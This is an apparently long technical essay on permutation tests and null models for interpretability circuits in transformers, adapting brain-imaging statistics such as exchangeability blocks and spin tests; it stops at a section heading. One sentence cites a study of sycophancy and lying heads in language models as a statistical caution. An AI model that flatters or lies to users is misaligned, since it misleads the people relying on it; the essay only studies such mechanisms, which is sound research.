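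The cause is the variance factor from the two-family example, $1 + (m-1)\bar\rho$ for $m$ genes with average correlation $\bar\rho$. CAMERA, a competitive test described in *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods*, estimates $\bar\rho$ from the data and widens the null distribution to match. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* applied CAMERA to 1,538 gene transcripts with an estimated average correlation of 0.185. The variance factor was 285, so the set contained about as much information as 5.4 independent transcripts, though the study warns that the correlation may be an overestimate.

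### Random genes against random brain maps

The closest precedent for overlapping circuits comes from neuroscience. Brain atlases record how strongly each gene is expressed in each region. Researchers can correlate each gene's expression with a map of some brain property, such as how many connections each region has. They then usually average the correlations within each category of the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of gene functions, and compare each average with averages for randomly chosen genes.

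In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021) found it suspicious that studies of very different brain properties kept reporting the same gene categories. "Chemical synaptic transmission" came up 19 times in the 76 published analyses they surveyed.

To measure the error rate, they generated 10,000 maps by giving every brain region a random number, ran the standard test on each, and counted how often each category was significant after correction for multiple testing. As a baseline, they repeated this with each gene's expression data randomised separately, which removes the correlations between genes. They also tried random maps in which nearby regions have similar values, as in most real maps.

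| Gene data | Random maps | Average false-positive rate (mouse, human) | Highest rate for any category (mouse, human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised gene by gene | Independent values | 0.002%, 0.002% | 0.03%, 0.03% |
| Real | Independent values | 1.5%, 1.0% | 23%, 25% |
| Real | Spatially smooth | 2.8%, 2.2% | 37%, 36% |

With real genes and independent map values, the average rate was 875 times the baseline in mice and 582 times in humans. Even an average of 1.5 percent is high, because the correction for multiple testing should have kept it near zero.

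The main cause is co-expression, meaning that genes in a category tend to be active in the same regions. If a random map resembles one gene's expression, it also resembles the expression of genes co-expressed with it, so the category's average correlation ends up far from zero. Randomly chosen genes are less co-expressed, so their correlations largely cancel and the null distribution is too narrow. The false-positive rate was 0.07 percent for "zymogen activation", a category with little co-expression, and 13 percent for "regulation of dendritic spine morphogenesis", whose genes are strongly co-expressed.

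Brain-related categories have especially high co-expression, so the false positives looked like sensible findings. Fulcher and colleagues also found that the published studies reported a category more often if it had a high false-positive rate.

They solved this by randomising the map instead of the genes. Every random map is compared with the same category, whose co-expression is preserved, so the null ensemble is as wide as it should be. Of the 14 real brain properties they tested, nine had at least one significant category with random genes, one did with random maps, and none did with spatially smooth random maps. For one pairing of a category with a cell type, the p-value was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with random genes, 0.01 with random maps and 0.06 with smooth ones.

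The two nulls disagreed in the other direction for the one property that remained significant, the density of inhibitory cells in the mouse cortex. For this property, 149 categories were significant against random maps but only eight against random genes. The density follows a gradient across the cortex that dominates gene expression generally, so many categories match it better than they match a random map, but few match it better than random genes do.

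### The same error with circuits that share heads

Fulcher and colleagues' analysis carries over to circuits if prompts take the place of brain regions.

| Brain study | Circuit study |
|---|---|
| Brain region | Prompt |
| Gene, with its expression in each region | Circuit, with its score on each prompt |
| Gene category | Family of circuits |
| Co-expression | Correlated scores due to shared heads |
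| Map of a brain property | Property of the prompts, such as whether a sum involves carrying |
| Drawing random genes | Drawing random circuits |
| Randomising the map | Shuffling the property over the prompts |

In the earlier family of 20 arithmetic circuits, each circuit has six shared heads and four of its own. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the family's scores are related to carrying, and in fact they aren't.

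1. The researcher scores the 20 circuits on 100 prompts. If the heads' contributions vary independently and equally from prompt to prompt, any two circuits' scores again have a correlation of 0.6.
2. The researcher correlates each circuit's scores with carrying. By chance, each of these correlations varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1.
3. The test statistic is the average of the 20 correlations. Because the circuits share heads, its standard deviation is $0.1\sqrt{(1 + 19 \times 0.6)/20}$, or about 0.079.
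4. For 20 random circuits with hardly any heads in common, the standard deviation of the average is only $0.1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.022.
5. A test at the 5 percent level based on random circuits therefore rejects when the average is beyond ±0.044. For the real family this happens about 58 percent of the time.

Shuffling the carry labels across prompts brings the error rate back to 5 percent. Every shuffle uses the same 20 circuits and their shared heads, so the shuffled averages also have a standard deviation of 0.079. Shuffling across prompts works where shuffling circuit labels could not because it tests only whether these particular circuits track carries in other prompts of the same kind, which is a narrower question.

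The prompts must be exchangeable, though. Prompts built from the same template resemble each other, as neighbouring brain regions do. If carrying is more common in some templates than in others, the permutation should shuffle labels only within each template.

Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes*, found a weakness in self-contained tests too. They tested 500 random gene sets against 1,000 random brain maps. Each gene set had a false-positive rate near the expected 5 percent, but the errors were concentrated in a few maps. With statistics that ignore the sign of a correlation, up to 74 maps matched more than 80 percent of the gene sets. In those maps, the correlations with all available genes tended to form two clusters, one positive and one negative. Averaging the signed correlations avoided the problem.

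Circuits could have the same problem if something like prompt length affects most heads. If the carry labels happened to correlate with length, nearly every circuit would be significant at once, and a researcher who reported ten significant circuits would be counting the same coincidence ten times.

A researcher needs both kinds of test to claim that a family of circuits is specifically related to carrying. Wei, de Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical testing in gene transcriptomic-neuroimaging associations*, argue for using both in brain research. In their simulations, fewer than 5 percent of the associations found by ordinary regression were specific both to the brain map and to the genes. For a fairer comparison, they also recommend random gene sets that either have the same average co-expression as the real set or are drawn from 2,957 genes that are especially active in the brain.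 Random circuits need similar matching, at least for how many heads they share.

### What random weights can rule out

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple testing to show what can go wrong without one.

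According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper cites examples from attribution, circuit discovery and other methods. It proposes running the same method on many randomised networks with the same architecture, then comparing the scores of the resulting explanations with the score from the trained network.

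The paper tries this with probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did better than chance at predicting whether film reviews were positive. But they weren't distinguishable on any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random copies.

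It also matters which weights are random. In a test with place names, the paper kept the trained word embeddings of the model Pythia-160M (the vectors that represent words at its input) and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the places' coordinates. The figure fell to about 38 percent after the random blocks, and rose slightly above the level of the embeddings after the trained blocks. The trained blocks clearly did better than random ones, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

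For circuits, the result also depends on the test statistic. If the statistic is accuracy on addition, a random network scores roughly at chance, so almost any circuit that does some addition will beat it. Using faithfulness can make the test too strict. If a random network gives nearly the same output for every prompt, even an almost empty circuit may reproduce that output, and a good circuit from the trained network might not score much higher.

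If a circuit beats random networks, that shows training contributed to the result, but other circuits in the trained network might perform equally well. The paper illustrates this ambiguity with a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the output perfectly when the other is set to zero. Comparing these two circuits with random networks can't help to choose between them.

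Intervening on the components does help. When $X$ is 0, setting $A$ to 1 changes the full network's output to 1, but a circuit containing only $B$ still gives 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the effect of every such intervention.

### Rerunning discovery inside the null

In the random-weight test, the researcher reruns the circuit-finding method from scratch on every network, rather than checking a random network for the same heads found in the trained one. The researcher must also rerun the method after shuffling labels if they used those labels to choose the circuit.

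Suppose the addition labels are meaningless and each of the 200 heads has an independent z-score for its association with them. The ten highest z-scores will average about 2.0 by chance. If the researcher keeps those ten heads fixed while shuffling the labels, their average will vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32. The observed value is more than six standard deviations from zero, so the p-value is tiny. If each shuffle instead selects its own top ten, the shuffled averages are also about 2.0 and the apparent effect disappears.

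Goeman and Bühlmann's test, which shuffles people, follows the same principle. After each shuffle, it recalculates every gene's p-value and makes a new list of the most significant genes. The gene sets can stay fixed because they come from a catalogue that doesn't depend on the data, whereas most circuits are found by searching the data.

Here is how rerunning would work for a claim that two tasks use different circuits.

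1. Find a circuit for each task and compute the Jaccard index of the two.
2. Pool the prompts from both tasks and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Run the whole search again on each group and compute the Jaccard index of the two new circuits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of Jaccard indices as low as the real one or lower, with the real one included in the count.

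The search in step 3 has to include every choice the researcher based on the data, such as the cut-off for including an edge. Alternatively, the researcher can find the circuit on one half of the prompts and test it on the other half. This allows the circuit to stay fixed during the shuffles, but leaves fewer prompts for each stage.

### Why a bootstrap is no substitute

Two circuits for the same task can differ a great deal, so without rerunning the search it's hard to judge whether an overlap of, say, 0.6 is low. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation for EAP-IG and related attribution methods on three language tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and ran the full search on each.

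Circuits from different bootstrap datasets had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Two bootstrap datasets should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so something besides sampling noise may have lowered the bootstrap average.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. For the approximate effects that attribution patching computes, it was often larger than the mean.

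Changing the search settings made an even bigger difference. In one Llama model, on a task about completing a year with a later one, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 percent of prompts.

A bootstrap measures how much a result varies, but it can't replace a null ensemble because each resampled prompt keeps its real label. Any association in the original data, real or accidental, therefore tends to reappear in the resamples. A search that returned the same MLP blocks for every task would have a Jaccard index of 1 between resamples.

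Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum average for calling a circuit stable. The circuits that Li and Subramani found in Gemma 2 2B could easily meet this threshold, because they contain nearly all of the model's MLP blocks and little else. But two of the tasks had identical circuits, so stability would not be evidence that a circuit is specific to its task.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar kind of stability for a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. The study repeated its search with three random seeds and different subsets of the prompts, and the resulting circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1.0. This shows that the search is repeatable, and a separate ablation control tested whether the model needs those particular edges.

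An unstable circuit, however, isn't necessarily false. In the tiny network with two copies of $X$, a search for the smallest faithful circuit might return $A$ for some bootstrap datasets and $B$ for others. The two circuits have a Jaccard index of zero, but each reproduces the network's output exactly.

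## Which heads and neurons may be swapped with one another?

Restricted permutation needs a rule for which items may be swapped. Brain-imaging researchers have worked out detailed rules because their studies often include siblings or several scans of the same person, and shuffling such data freely is invalid.

### Exchangeability blocks

Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, divide observations into exchangeability blocks and describe two kinds of shuffle.

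A within-block shuffle reorders observations only within their own block. It is valid if all the observations in a block are related to each other in the same way. They may be correlated, as long as every pair is equally correlated. The blocks may differ in size.

A whole-block shuffle moves blocks as units and keeps the order inside each one. It suits data in which the observations in a block are related unevenly but every block has the same pattern, such as three scans per person of which the first two are always the most alike. The blocks must all be the same size. (Circuits that a researcher extracts repeatedly from the same model can form blocks of this kind too.)

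Items that are swapped must also have the same variance. Winkler and colleagues call a set of observations with equal variance a variance group, and they forbid shuffles that mix groups. The null ensembles for game labels showed that spread can change a lot with depth in a language model, so it is safest to treat each layer as its own variance group.

Variance groups also affect the choice of test statistic, because a few noisy groups can dominate the result. In one of the simulations, four groups had 40, 30, 20 and 10 observations and variances of 15, 10, 5 and 1. The usual $F$ statistic detected a real difference between the groups 10 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a statistic that weights each group by the inverse of its variance. For attention heads, a simple equivalent is to standardise the scores within each layer before combining layers.

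### Nested blocks

Families have more structure than a single set of blocks can describe. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, therefore allow blocks within blocks and draw them as a tree whose leaves are the observations. Each branching point, or node, has a plus sign if the branches below it may be swapped and a minus sign if they must stay in place. Two branches may be swapped only if they have the same size and the same internal covariance structure.

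If nine families each have a pair of identical twins and a pair of ordinary siblings, whole families can swap with one another. Within a family, the twins can swap with each other and so can the ordinary siblings, but a twin can't swap with an ordinary sibling, because twins resemble each other more than ordinary siblings do.

The number of permitted permutations is a product over the nodes with a plus sign:

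$$\prod_{v} \frac{B_v!}{\prod_m B_{v,m}!}$$

Here $B_v$ is the number of branches at node $v$, and $B_{v,m}$ is the number of copies of the $m$-th distinct branch. The denominator matters only if some branches are identical in the variable under test, because swapping identical branches changes nothing. With no identical branches, the nine families can be arranged in $9!$ ways, and the members within each family in $2 \times 2$ ways. The total is $4^9 \times 9!$, or about $10^{11}$, compared with about $4 \times 10^{41}$ for a free shuffle of 36 people.

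### False positives and the cost in power

Winkler and colleagues simulated these nine families to see how ignoring family structure affects a test. They generated an outcome and a predictor with no real relationship, chose how strongly family members resembled each other on each variable, and tested for an association at the 5 percent level.

| Correlation between identical twins | False positives, free shuffle | False positives, restricted shuffle |
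|---|---|---|
| 0.8 in the outcome, 0 in the predictor | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.4 in both | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 in both | 10.4% | 5.0% |

The free shuffle fails only if both variables run in families. The size of the error follows from the correlations. If $r_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ are the correlations between people $i$ and $j$ in the outcome and the predictor, the variance of the association is larger than the free shuffle implies by a factor of about

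$$1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} r_{ij}\,q_{ij}$$

In the last row of the table, twins have a correlation of 0.8 and other siblings 0.4. For a twin, the inner sum is $0.64 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.96$, and for an ordinary sibling it is $3 \times 0.16 = 0.48$. The average is 0.72, so the true variance is 1.72 times what the shuffle implies. A one-sided test should reject about 10.5 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

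Restricting the shuffles reduces power somewhat. Winkler and colleagues simulated independent data with a real effect, for which the free shuffle is valid, and analysed them as if they had block structure. For the nine families, power fell only from 49 to 48 percent. In a small design with five blocks of three observations, it fell from 48 to 35 percent with within-block shuffles alone and from 45 to 38 percent with whole-block shuffles alone. Allowing both kinds of shuffle nearly eliminated the loss.

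Across nine designs, the average loss closely tracked how many observations a typical shuffle moves. A random reordering leaves one item in place on average, regardless of the number of items. Shuffling within blocks therefore leaves about one item per block unmoved, so fewer observations move when the data are split into many small blocks.

The same study also analysed real data from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-scanning study that recruited twins and their siblings. The analysis compared the height, weight and body mass index of about 500 people with the area and thickness of their cortex at thousands of points. Free shuffling produced four small significant regions, even after correction for the number of points. All four disappeared when the shuffles preserved family structure.

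It isn't certain that the four regions were false positives, but Winkler and colleagues found none of them in earlier studies of body size and the cortex, and two consisted of a single point. Low power is an unlikely explanation, because the restricted shuffle lowered power by only about one percentage point in simulations with the project's family structure.

### The tree for a transformer

Building such a tree for a transformer starts with the rearrangements that leave its output unchanged. Renumbering the heads within a layer is one, because the layer adds up their outputs. Renumbering the neurons in an MLP block is another. Each neuron computes a number from the block's input and adds that multiple of its own output vector, so a neuron can move if its incoming and outgoing weights move with it, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*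 sets out.

Heads in different layers have no such symmetry, since a head in layer 5 can read what layer 4 wrote but not the reverse. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, proved that, under mild conditions, an attention layer's only symmetries are reorderings of its heads and certain changes of coordinates inside each head. The whole model's symmetries are combinations of these layer-by-layer changes, so none of them moves a head to another layer.

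A permutation must move each head as a whole. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) includes an example with two heads of four coordinates each. The eight coordinates have $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, but only $(4!)^2 \times 2! = 1{,}152$ of these keep each head's coordinates together. The others mix coordinates from different heads and in general change the output.

Many current models add another level of nesting. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *More Value per Key* (Elata, Lamprecht and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for merging key heads to speed up such models. When the method reorders the key heads, it also has to reorder the query, value and output weights to keep every group together. A query head can therefore swap places with others in its group, and a whole group can swap with another group, but a single head can't change groups.

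Here is the tree for a model whose layers have 32 query heads in eight groups of four, and $n$ neurons in each MLP block.

| Node | Branches | May they be swapped? | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Layers | No | 1 |
| Layer | Attention and MLP block | No | 1 |
| Attention | 8 groups of query heads | Yes | $8!$ |
| Each group | 4 query heads | Yes | $4!$ |
| MLP block | $n$ neurons | Yes | $n!$ |

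The attention heads in one layer have $8! \times (4!)^8$ permitted arrangements, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$. A shuffle that ignored the groups would draw from $32!$ arrangements, or about $3 \times 10^{35}$, nearly all of which break up groups.

Breaking up groups can cause false positives. Suppose a researcher scores every head on two unrelated tasks, and the scores of heads in the same group have a correlation of 0.5 on each task. The variance factor is then $1 + 3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.75$. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level that shuffles heads freely within each layer would reject about 11 percent of the time. Shuffling whole groups, and heads within groups, avoids the problem.

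### From symmetry to probability

The symmetry described so far concerns only what a network computes. A permutation test also requires the trained heads to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* that exchangeability follows from the symmetry. For the heads in a layer, the argument goes as follows.

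1. Before training, the heads have random weights from the same distribution, so they are exchangeable.
2. Swapping two heads doesn't change the network's output, so it doesn't change the loss. The heads' gradients simply swap places too.
3. Swapping two heads and then taking a training step therefore gives the same network as taking the step and then swapping them. Each step preserves exchangeability, and so does the whole of training.
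4. Scores are exchangeable too, provided the scoring method treats all heads alike.

The probability here is over random initialisations. A trained network is fixed, but which of its heads became number 3 depended on its random initialisation.

Step 3 holds only if the optimiser treats heads alike. According to *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026), the common optimisers SGD and Adam do so if their internal state starts at zero, interchangeable weights have the same settings, and neither the loss nor the stopping rule depends on the numbering. Anything tied to a particular index can break the symmetry. For example, some transformers use ALiBi, which gives each head in a layer a different fixed penalty for attending to distant words, so the heads' numbers aren't arbitrary.

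In grouped-query models, the same argument gives exchangeability only for the nested shuffles in the tree.

### One network, two tasks

Suppose the heads in a layer have scores $x_1, \dots, x_h$ on one task and $y_1, \dots, y_h$ on another. The pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are exchangeable by the theorem. This joint exchangeability allows only shuffles that keep each head's two scores together.

Joint exchangeability alone isn't enough to test whether the tasks use the same heads. If each shuffle moves a head's two scores together, it changes neither the correlation between the scores nor the number of heads that rank highly on both tasks. Every shuffle therefore gives the observed value, so the p-value is always 1.

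Researchers hold the $x$ scores fixed and shuffle the $y$ scores, which breaks the pairing between each head's two scores. This is valid only if $(x, \pi y)$ has the same distribution as $(x, y)$ for every permitted reordering $\pi$. That condition holds if the two lists are independent given the layer, because the $y$ scores are exchangeable on their own.

Training guarantees this independence only when the $x$ and $y$ scores come from two networks with separate random initialisations, because head 3 in one then has no connection with head 3 in the other. That case is of little interest. For two tasks in one network, the architecture doesn't make the scores independent, so independence given the layer is the null hypothesis. A small p-value is evidence against it but doesn't explain why the scores are related.

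Circuits for different tasks may overlap because some heads have large outputs. Attribution scores scale with changes in activation, so these heads may score highly on every task. Suppose a model has 26 layers of eight heads, and output size accounts for 30 percent of the variation in scores on each task, while the rest is independent across tasks. The scores on two tasks then have a correlation of 0.3, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level that shuffles within layers will reject the null more than 99 percent of the time. Even if output size accounts for only 10 percent of the variation, the test will reject the null about 38 percent of the time.

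These rejections are correct, because the scores really are dependent, but they don't show that the two tasks share a mechanism. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* also shuffled within layers when it compared sycophancy and lying heads, so its result needs the same caution.

### Finer blocks

A researcher can control for output size by shuffling heads only with others of similar output size. In the example above, they could sort the eight heads in each layer by output size and split them into two bands of four or four bands of two. The table shows roughly how often output size alone would then make the test reject, if output size accounts for 30 percent of the variation and all the quantities are normally distributed.

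| Heads may swap within | Heads moved by an average shuffle, out of 208 | Rejections due to output size |
|---|---|---|
| A layer | 182 | over 99% |
| A layer and one of two size bands | 156 | 60% |
| A layer and one of four size bands | 104 | 20% |

Finer bands help, but the rate stays above 5 percent because even heads in the same pair differ somewhat in size. Finer bands also reduce power. With four bands, a correlation within the blocks has to be about a third larger than with whole layers to give the same p-value.

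Regression is an alternative to bands. Winkler and colleagues compared ten ways of handling nuisance variables in simulations, and the Freedman–Lane procedure was one of the two most reliable. It could also be applied to heads.

1. Predict the second task's scores from output size and layer, and keep the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores).
2. Shuffle the residuals within each layer and add them back to the predictions.
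3. Fit a regression that predicts these new scores from the first task's scores, output size and layer. The statistic is the $t$-value for the first task's scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and compare the results with the $t$-value for the unshuffled scores.

The test is only approximately valid, because residuals aren't perfectly exchangeable even when the underlying errors are. It also assumes that the regression correctly describes the effect of output size.

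Either approach requires a sensible measure of size. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one can multiply a head's value weights (which read information) by any positive number and divide its output weights (which write information) by the same number without changing what the head does. The size of the value weights is therefore arbitrary, as is the size of their gradient. This rescaling doesn't affect the size of what the head writes to the residual stream. In the gated MLP blocks of Llama-style models, the size of a neuron's activation is arbitrary in the same way, so one should multiply the activation by the length of the neuron's output vector.

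One argument against matching on size is that a head may write large outputs because many tasks rely on it. Shuffling it only with other large heads would then hide some of the sharing that the researcher wants to detect. I would be wary of using either test alone, because the shuffle within layers tests whether two tasks favour the same heads, while the size-matched shuffle tests whether they do so more than output size would explain.

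Blocks can also separate types of component, though each added distinction makes them smaller. Heads clearly shouldn't be swapped with MLPs. One could further separate heads that attend to the previous token from other heads, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found previous-token heads in the shared core much more often.

### Running out of shuffles

If the shuffle is restricted enough, it can't produce a small p-value. MLP blocks are the extreme case because each layer has only one, so a shuffle within layers and component types can't move it. A circuit made only of MLP blocks therefore has one permitted arrangement and a p-value of 1, whatever the data. Li and Subramani's circuits in Gemma 2 2B consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks.

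For circuits made of heads, the denominator in the counting rule matters because swapping two heads that are both in the circuit, or both outside it, leaves the circuit unchanged. If $k$ of a layer's $n$ heads are in the circuit, the layer has $\binom{n}{k}$ distinct arrangements, and the total is the product of these counts over all layers. The smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by that total.

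| Circuit, in layers of eight heads | Smallest p-value, shuffling within layers | Smallest p-value, with four size bands per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One head in each of two layers | 1/64 (0.016) | 1/4 (0.25) |
| One head in each of four layers | 1/4,096 (0.0002) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| One head in each of six layers | 1/262,144 (0.000004) | 1/64 (0.016) |

Drawing more random shuffles can't lower this limit. In the first row, about one in 64 draws reproduces the observed arrangement, so with 10,000 draws the estimated p-value will still be about 0.016 or higher.

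Grouped-query attention can limit swaps further. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two key heads per layer, each with its own group of query heads. If a claim concerns whole groups, such as which group handles a task, each layer allows only two arrangements. A p-value below 0.05 then requires at least five layers, and one below 0.001 requires at least ten.

Within-layer shuffles can't test some claims, however many shuffles there are. For example, they can't test whether addition heads are concentrated in late layers, because they never change how many addition heads each layer contains.

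A researcher can calculate the smallest possible p-value from the blocks and the circuit's membership before running the test. If that value is too high, they could merge some of the blocks, but only if the heads in them are interchangeable. It is best to choose the blocks before looking at any p-values, because if the researcher tried several sets of blocks and reported the smallest p-value, the test would no longer control false positives.

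## What if importance varies smoothly from layer to layer?

Shuffling heads within layers can't test claims about depth, such as the claim that two tasks rely on the same layers. A researcher could instead add up each task's attribution scores within each layer to get a depth profile, with one number per layer, and then correlate the two profiles.

Shuffling the layers of one profile to get a p-value treats layers as exchangeable, but neighbouring layers are likely to have similar scores. Layer 8, for example, reads the same residual stream as layer 7, changed only by what layer 7 added. Brain researchers have the same problem with maps of the cortex, and have developed nulls that preserve smoothness. One of these can also be used for transformers, though most can't.

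### Why unrelated smooth profiles correlate

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. As an extreme case, suppose a layer's importance to a task always rises or falls in a straight line with depth. Any two tasks' profiles then have a correlation of 1 or −1, even if the tasks are unrelated, and a free shuffle gives a tiny p-value every time.

Milder smoothness also causes errors. Suppose the correlation between the scores of adjacent layers is 0.8, and is multiplied by 0.8 for each additional layer of distance. In a 12-layer model, the correlation between two unrelated profiles then has more than twice the variance that a free shuffle implies. At the 5 percent level, the shuffle test rejects a true null hypothesis roughly a quarter of the time.

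The problem is worse for brain maps. NiSpace's *Null map performance* (2026), a benchmark for a brain-imaging toolbox, reports that a comparison of two typical maps contains only about ten independent observations, whether the maps have 70 regions or 400. Free shuffles gave false positives in 60 to 70 percent of tests.

The usual measure of smoothness is Moran's $I$. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, write it as

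$$I = \frac{1}{W_0}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j$$

Here $z_i$ is the value at place $i$ after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, $w_{ij}$ is the closeness of places $i$ and $j$, and $W_0$ is the sum of all the $w_{ij}$. For a chain of 12 layers, we can set $w_{ij}$ to 1 for adjacent layers and 0 otherwise. Moran's $I$ is then the average of $z_i z_{i+1}$ over the 11 adjacent pairs. A straight-line profile has $I = 0.82$, a profile that alternates between two values has $I = -1$, and randomly shuffled layers have an average $I$ of −0.09.

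A suitable null ensemble would contain random profiles that are about as smooth as the original.

### Rotating the cortex

The most widely used method for brain maps is the spin test. It has three steps.

1. Project the folded surface of the cortex onto a sphere, with the map's values attached.
2. Rotate the sphere by a random angle.
3. Give each point on the original sphere the value of the nearest rotated point, and project the result back onto the cortex.

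The rotation preserves every distance on the sphere, so it preserves the map's smoothness. The null hypothesis is that all orientations of the map are equally likely, which assumes smoothness is the same everywhere.

The projection can raise the spin test's false-positive rate because it stretches some distances and shrinks others. Bazinet, Liu and Misic simulated unrelated smooth maps, some directly on a sphere and others on the folded cortex. The false-positive rate was 5 percent at every level of smoothness for the sphere maps, but it rose with smoothness for the cortex maps. Rotation changed Moran's $I$ by an average of 0.0007 on the sphere and 0.03 on the cortex.

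No projection can avoid the distortion entirely, because the cortex and a sphere have different curvature. In the simulations, discarding the worst 77.5 percent of rotations lowered the error rate to 5 percent. However, the remaining rotated maps were more like the original, which makes real associations harder to detect. Rotation also moves the medial wall, a region on the inner side of each hemisphere with no cortical data, onto parts of the cortex that have data.

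For a chain of layers, the equivalent of a rotation is a cyclic shift, which moves the last scores to the start. This puts the scores of layers 12 and 1 side by side, although layer 12 is nearest the output and layer 1 is nearest the input. If the profile is a straight line, Moran's $I$ falls from 0.82 to 0.59 after a shift by six layers, and to 0.40 after a shift by one. There are also only 12 shifts, so the p-value can't fall below 1/12, or 0.083.

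Because the layers form a chain, the only order other than the original that preserves all distances between them is a complete reversal. Using the reversal in a permutation test assumes that the first and last layers are interchangeable, and with only two arrangements the p-value is at least 0.5.

### Matching the variogram

Another approach is to generate new maps that are as smooth as the original, instead of moving the original. A variogram gives half the average squared difference between the values at two points, as a function of the distance between the points. In a smooth map, it starts low and rises with distance.

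BrainSMASH, a program for generating random brain maps, first shuffles the original map's values freely. It then smooths and rescales the shuffled map so that its variogram matches that of the original. It needs only the distances between places, so it also works for structures deep in the brain that the spin test can't handle. It assumes that one variogram describes the whole map and that a smoothed random process can reproduce that variogram.

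The match can fail at longer distances. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*, found that BrainSMASH maps were too rough at distances beyond the smoothing width, which makes the null distribution too narrow. They compared the main pattern of gene expression in the cortex with a map based on studies of cognitive function. The p-value was 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with their own method.

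A depth profile provides very little data for estimating a variogram. With 12 layers, there are 11 pairs at distance one but only two at distance ten and one at distance eleven. A steady trend is also a problem, because the variogram of a straight line keeps rising with the square of the distance, while that of a stationary process, one that behaves the same way at every depth, levels off.

### Rotating geometric eigenmodes

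Koussis and colleagues' method treats a brain map as a sum of waves. Any surface has a set of natural wave patterns, called geometric eigenmodes, much as a drum has natural vibrations. The cortex's patterns range from broad waves across its whole surface to fine ripples.

1. Compute the eigenmodes and find how strongly each one contributes to the map.
2. Sort them into groups of similar wavelength, with three in the first group, five in the second, seven in the third, and so on.
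3. Rescale the eigenmodes in each group as if they all had the same wavelength, mix them with a random rotation, and undo the rescaling.
4. Add up the mixed eigenmodes using the original strengths.

The random map has about as much variation at each wavelength as the original, but its peaks and troughs are in different places. Its values tend towards a normal distribution, so an optional last step restores the original values. The method assumes that eigenmodes of similar wavelength are interchangeable.

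In a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of unrelated maps at each level of smoothness, this method's false-positive rate stayed between 2.1 and 5.6 percent. The table gives the rates for smooth and very smooth maps.

| Method | Smooth maps ($\alpha = 2$) | Very smooth maps ($\alpha = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenmode rotation | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2% | 36.3% |

(Koussis and colleagues' summary table gives 13.5 percent as the maximum for the spin test.) The number of eigenmodes in these tests fell from 2,500 for the roughest simulated maps to between three and eight for the smoothest. With real data, a researcher has to estimate the map's smoothness.

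Keeping error rates correct also reduced power, because even strong correlations between very smooth maps can arise by chance. The method worked when the front and back halves of a map differed moderately in smoothness, but it gave too many false positives when the difference was large.

The main earlier comparison is by Markello and Misic (2021). Its companion page, *Simulated data analyses*, describes simulated maps with smoothness settings from 0 to 3. It lists nine null procedures, including several versions of the spin test, and specifies 10,000 random maps per test. According to Koussis and colleagues' summary of the results, the spin test and variogram matching gave false positives on very smooth maps at 2 to 10 times the expected rate, or 10 to 50 percent for a test at the 5 percent level.

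Eigenmode rotation can do very little on a chain of layers, because a chain has only one wave of each length. On a surface, several waves of similar length run in different directions, and the method rotates them as a group. Each group on a chain has a single member, so the only way to change it without altering its strength is to flip its sign. Flipping signs is itself a method, called Moran spectral randomisation.

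### Flipping signs in a 12-layer chain

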